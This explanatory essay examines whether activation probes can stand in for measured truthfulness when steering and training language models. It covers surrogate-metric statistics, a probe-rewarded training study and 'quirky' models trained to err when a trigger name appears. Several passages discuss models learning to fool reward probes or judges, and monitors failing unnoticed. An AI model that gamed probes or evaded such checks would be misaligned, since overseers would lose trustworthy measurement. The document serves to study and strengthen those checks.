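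| Change | Effect on the score | Effect of each point of score on the outcome | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| C | +2 | +0.5 | +1 |
| D | +2 | −0.5 | −1 |

Half of the changes do harm, whether they raise the score by 1 or by 2, so the size of the rise doesn't predict whether a change will do harm. This happens because, in the example, the link between score and outcome reverses from one change to the next. Something similar happened in a real model, Gemma, whose truth direction reversed within a single conversation.

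In the opposite example, each change adds the same amount to the score and to the outcome, by separate routes, so the effect on the score perfectly predicts the effect on the outcome. Prentice's condition still fails, because knowing whether a user got the change helps predict that user's outcome even when we already know the score. A probe could likewise predict well how new steering vectors affect the answers without lying on the causal path to those answers, provided the new vectors work the same way as the old ones.

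Noise can hide a strong relationship. Both effects are estimates, since an eval has a limited number of tasks and an A/B test has a limited number of users. With a large collection of changes, the R² we observe approaches

κ_S · κ_Y · R²

where R² describes the true effects, κ_S is the share of the variation in the eval estimates that reflects real differences between changes, and κ_Y is the same share for the user outcome. In Schultzberg's running example κ_S is 0.8 and κ_Y is 0.5, so a true R² of 0.6 shrinks to 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24. A team that saw 0.24 might wrongly discard a useful eval.

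The remedy is to estimate how much of the variation is sampling error and subtract it. In simulations with 200 changes, this removed most of the bias, but the corrected estimates were still imprecise. When the sampling error was as large as the real variation and the true R² was 0.5, a typical estimate was off by about 0.17.

More data doesn't help if the judge's error rates differ between the two versions. Schultzberg gives the example of a judge that recognises 90% of good answers and 95% of bad ones from the old version, but only 87% of good answers from the new one. If the new version raises the share of good answers from 63% to 65%, the judge's ratings will show a fall of 0.25 points. Steering could easily cause this kind of error, because it often changes the length and tone of answers as well as their content. People would need to grade a sample of both steered and unsteered answers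 to measure the judge's error on each.

Schultzberg also tried the method on real data from 183 headline tests by the website Upworthy. The eval was GPT-4o-mini's rating of how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the outcome was how often people clicked. The corrected R² was 0.023. The measurements were fairly precise, so noise doesn't explain the weak relationship. To limit to 10% the risk of adopting a headline that brought no gain in clicks, the fitted rule required the rating to rise by 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every headline had to go to an A/B test. Clear headlines don't necessarily attract clicks, so this is one example of a precise eval that is a poor surrogate, not evidence that most evals are poor surrogates.

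Even a good surrogate is enough to decide only some cases. In the running example, with a true R² of 0.6 and the same 10% limit, the rule approved 14% of changes and rejected 6%. The other 80% still needed an A/B test.

### A trial of many steering vectors

Schultzberg doesn't discuss steering. The following design is our own extension of the method, with each steering vector as one trial:

1. **Fix the class.** Choose one model, one way of adding vectors and one purpose, such as reducing false answers to factual questions.
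2. **Make many vectors.** Build perhaps 100, from different training data, layers and fitting methods. Ten strengths of the same vector don't count as ten trials.
3. **Measure the surrogate.** Run a set of prompts with and without each vector. Have an unsteered copy of the model read the finished answers, and score them with a probe that played no part in making the vectors.
4. **Measure the outcome.** On different prompts, compare the share of correct and useful answers with and without steering. The graders shouldn't know which answers are which.
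5. **Estimate the association.** Correct for sampling error and calculate R².
6. **Test the prediction.** Hide each vector's effect on accuracy in turn, and predict it from the other vectors.

Fixing the class matters because pooling different classes can create an association that is absent within each one. Schultzberg constructs an example with two classes of change, in each of which the eval has an R² of 0. One class has higher average effects on both measures, so the pooled R² is 0.81. Adding random vectors to the collection could do the same, because they would cluster near zero on both measures while the vectors built from real data clustered higher. Random vectors therefore belong in the design as controls but not in the calculation of R².

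The surrogate and the outcome should be measured on different prompts so that their chance errors are unrelated. If both are measured on the same prompts, and those prompts happen to suit a vector, both scores will be too high. In Schultzberg's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors raised the average estimate of R² to 0.86, when the true value was 0.60.

The number of prompts matters as well. Suppose the vectors' true effects on accuracy have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, steering fixes and breaks answers at the rates in the 1,000-prompt example, and we can measure the surrogate exactly. A true R² of 0.6 would then appear, before correction, as:

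| Prompts per vector | Standard error of the change in accuracy | Observed R² |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 2.4 points | 0.25 |
| 1,000 | 1.2 points | 0.45 |
| 4,000 | 0.6 points | 0.55 |

With 1,000 prompts per vector, 100 vectors could require 200,000 graded answers. If the questions have short, known answers, a program can do most of the grading. This is a lot of work for a steering study, but far less than the equivalent in medicine, where each point on the graph represents a clinical trial.

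A high R² would allow the developer to use the probe to screen new vectors of the same kind. It wouldn't justify using the probe to screen vectors for another model or vectors that work by a different mechanism, just as evidence from blood pressure pills isn't enough to show that a procedure on the kidneys' nerves benefits patients.

### Why testing has to continue after release

Once a company approves changes on eval results alone, it no longer learns how those changes affect users. If the eval later stops predicting the outcome, the company will have little evidence of it, because only changes with middling eval results still go to an A/B test, and those tests may show much the same results as before.

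In Schultzberg's simulation of this, large gains on the eval stopped benefiting users partway through, as might happen if developers learned to tailor their changes to the judge. The company kept approving about 19 of every 150 changes, but 31% of those now failed to help users, compared with a promised maximum of 10%. Monitoring the remaining A/B tests revealed the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company instead A/B tested a random 40% of the changes it would otherwise have approved without a test, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically within three or four rounds of decisions.

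The equivalent for steering would be to run a random sample of real prompts with and without steering, showing the user only one of the two answers. Fact-checkers would then grade both answers without knowing which was steered. With 1,000 prompts a month, the standard error would be about 1.2 points, which is small enough to detect the disappearance of a 4-point gain but not a drop from 4 points to 3. Users' complaints couldn't replace the random sample, because people who receive a convincing false answer have no reason to complain.

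### A probe that guided training, and the check that followed

*Features as Rewards* gives an example of an outside check on a probe, although the method trains the model instead of steering it. When probes flagged a claim as probably false, Prasad and colleagues asked the model to keep, correct or withdraw it. In training, they rewarded the corrections and withdrawals that other probes scored highly.

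The trained model on its own accounted for only 10 points of the 58% fall in false claims. The rest depended on using the probes at run time. The system generated 32 responses to each flagged claim, found the most common action among them, and used the probes to pick the best response that took that action. The largest part of the fall came from inserting the chosen responses into the text, after which the model made fewer errors. Without insertion, false claims fell by 31%. The original, untrained model achieved about the same reduction when the probes flagged its claims and the system inserted its corrections. A good part of the benefit therefore came from flagging errors and asking the model to reconsider.

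The probes caught 56% of the trained model's false claims. Of those, the model corrected 22%, withdrew 36% and mishandled 42%, so some resolved errors did not become right answers.

To keep the model from learning to fool the reward probes, the team ran them on a frozen copy of the original model during training. After training, the probes chose responses equally well from the original model's activations and the trained model's. In a separate test on the original model, selecting by probe score from more candidate responses kept raising the share of claims handled properly, at least up to 256 candidates. Later work at the same company supports using a frozen copy. When Fel and colleagues trained models to be less harmful, rewards from a frozen copy reduced harm more than rewards from probes they kept updating, for the same usefulness, and left the trained model easier to monitor.

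Prasad and colleagues also checked for side effects. The trained model made about as many factual claims per answer as the original (63.4 versus 63.6), so it hadn't improved by making fewer claims. Its scores on ten standard benchmarks were similar to the original's, and the largest drop was 2 points, on the MMLU exam questions.

The final evaluation was only partly independent of the probes. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, using web search, identified the false claims in the finished answers. It worked from text rather than activations, so it provided a check on the probes. But it had also labelled the probes' training data, with the same prompts and tools. If Gemini tends to miss some kind of false claim, the probes will learn to miss it too, training may encourage such claims, and the final evaluation will not catch them.

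A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. In the training data, Gemini marked about 15 claims per answer as false. Suppose it missed 2 more false claims per answer from the original model and 4 per answer from the new system. The measured count would fall by 58%, from 15 to 6.3, but the real count would fall by only 39%, from 17 to 10.3. The team also audited the labels by hand, which offers some protection. Grading by people who had no part in labelling the training data, or by an unrelated model, would offer more.

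### Questions whose answers nobody can check

Each of these tests needs someone who can check the model's answers. A truth direction would be most valuable when nobody can, such as when a model has worked out something no expert knows. Researchers can only simulate this situation, by withholding known answers from the method and using them later to grade it.

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) made 96 models by retraining each of eight open models separately on 12 kinds of question. Each retrained model was supposed to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice, and to make a systematic mistake when it contained the name Bob, such as accepting a sum whose first digit was one too high. The team trained probes only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and tested them on the hardest quarter of Bob's, so the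 probes had to carry over to harder questions and to a setting in which the model gave wrong answers.

The best type of probe reached an average AUROC of 0.79. A probe that predicted Bob's answers would have scored 0.53, and one trained on the truth in Alice's prompts scored 0.87 on Alice's hard questions. The best type therefore recovered about 75% of the gap between those two scores. This share varied by subject, from 40% on school science to 92% on questions about which hemisphere a city is in.

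Probes in the middle layers tended to keep tracking the truth in Bob's prompts, while those in later layers sometimes switched to tracking what the model was about to say. The team used the earliest layer where a probe did nearly as well as at the best layer, which they could find using only easy questions with checked answers. Probes trained without labels did worse. Contrast-consistent search recovered 54% of the gap when the team fitted it to Alice's easy questions, but only 15% when they fitted it to everything, including the hard questions it was supposed to help with.

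These results are encouraging, but the experiment is easier than the real case in some ways. The models had learned to make mistakes when a particular name appeared in the prompt, and they probably still worked out the right answer first. Recovery fell from 76% to 69% when the team retrained all of a model's weights instead of making a light adjustment. People also knew the answers to all the hard questions, so the experiment can't distinguish a probe for truth from a probe for what informed people believe. And the team mainly tested whether probes could read the truth, not whether steering could make the models state it.

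Later results are more mixed. Poulis and colleagues found poor transfer from simple facts to statements that require counting, with all five of their prompt formats. The quirky models may have given a different result because Mallen and colleagues' hard questions were mostly harder examples of the same task, such as sums with larger numbers. Counting cities, by contrast, requires an operation that recalling one fact does not.

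Canavan and colleagues tested transfer to a less similar task. They trained a probe on statements about which of two numbers is larger, then used it to tell malicious sequences of computer commands from safe ones. It reached an AUROC of 0.87 on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 but only 0.67 on the 8-billion-parameter version. Mallen and colleagues also found that transfer improved with more capable models. Larger models might therefore do better still, but two studies of open models are weak evidence for that.

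Some questions have no factual answer, and a good method should identify them. Canavan and colleagues mixed solutions to maths problems with political opinions. Ideally, a method would give the solutions very high or very low truth scores and the opinions scores in between, so that the maths accounted for nearly all the variation in scores. If the method were equally confident about both, the maths would account for 50%. For every method that did not use correct labels for the task, the figure was below 60%. A system that steers whenever a truth score is low would treat many political opinions as errors to correct.

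A developer could also simulate the use of steering on questions whose answers nobody can check. The developer would build the vector from questions that non-experts can label, steer the model on harder ones, and have experts grade the answers, recording the gain at each level of difficulty. If steering added 6 points of accuracy on easy questions, 4 on moderate ones and 2 on the hardest that experts can grade, there would be little reason to expect a gain on questions too hard for experts to grade. If the gain were the same at every level, there would be more reason to expect one, but that would still be an extrapolation. Canavan and colleagues warn that when nobody can check the answers, a method may fail without anyone noticing until the consequences are severe.
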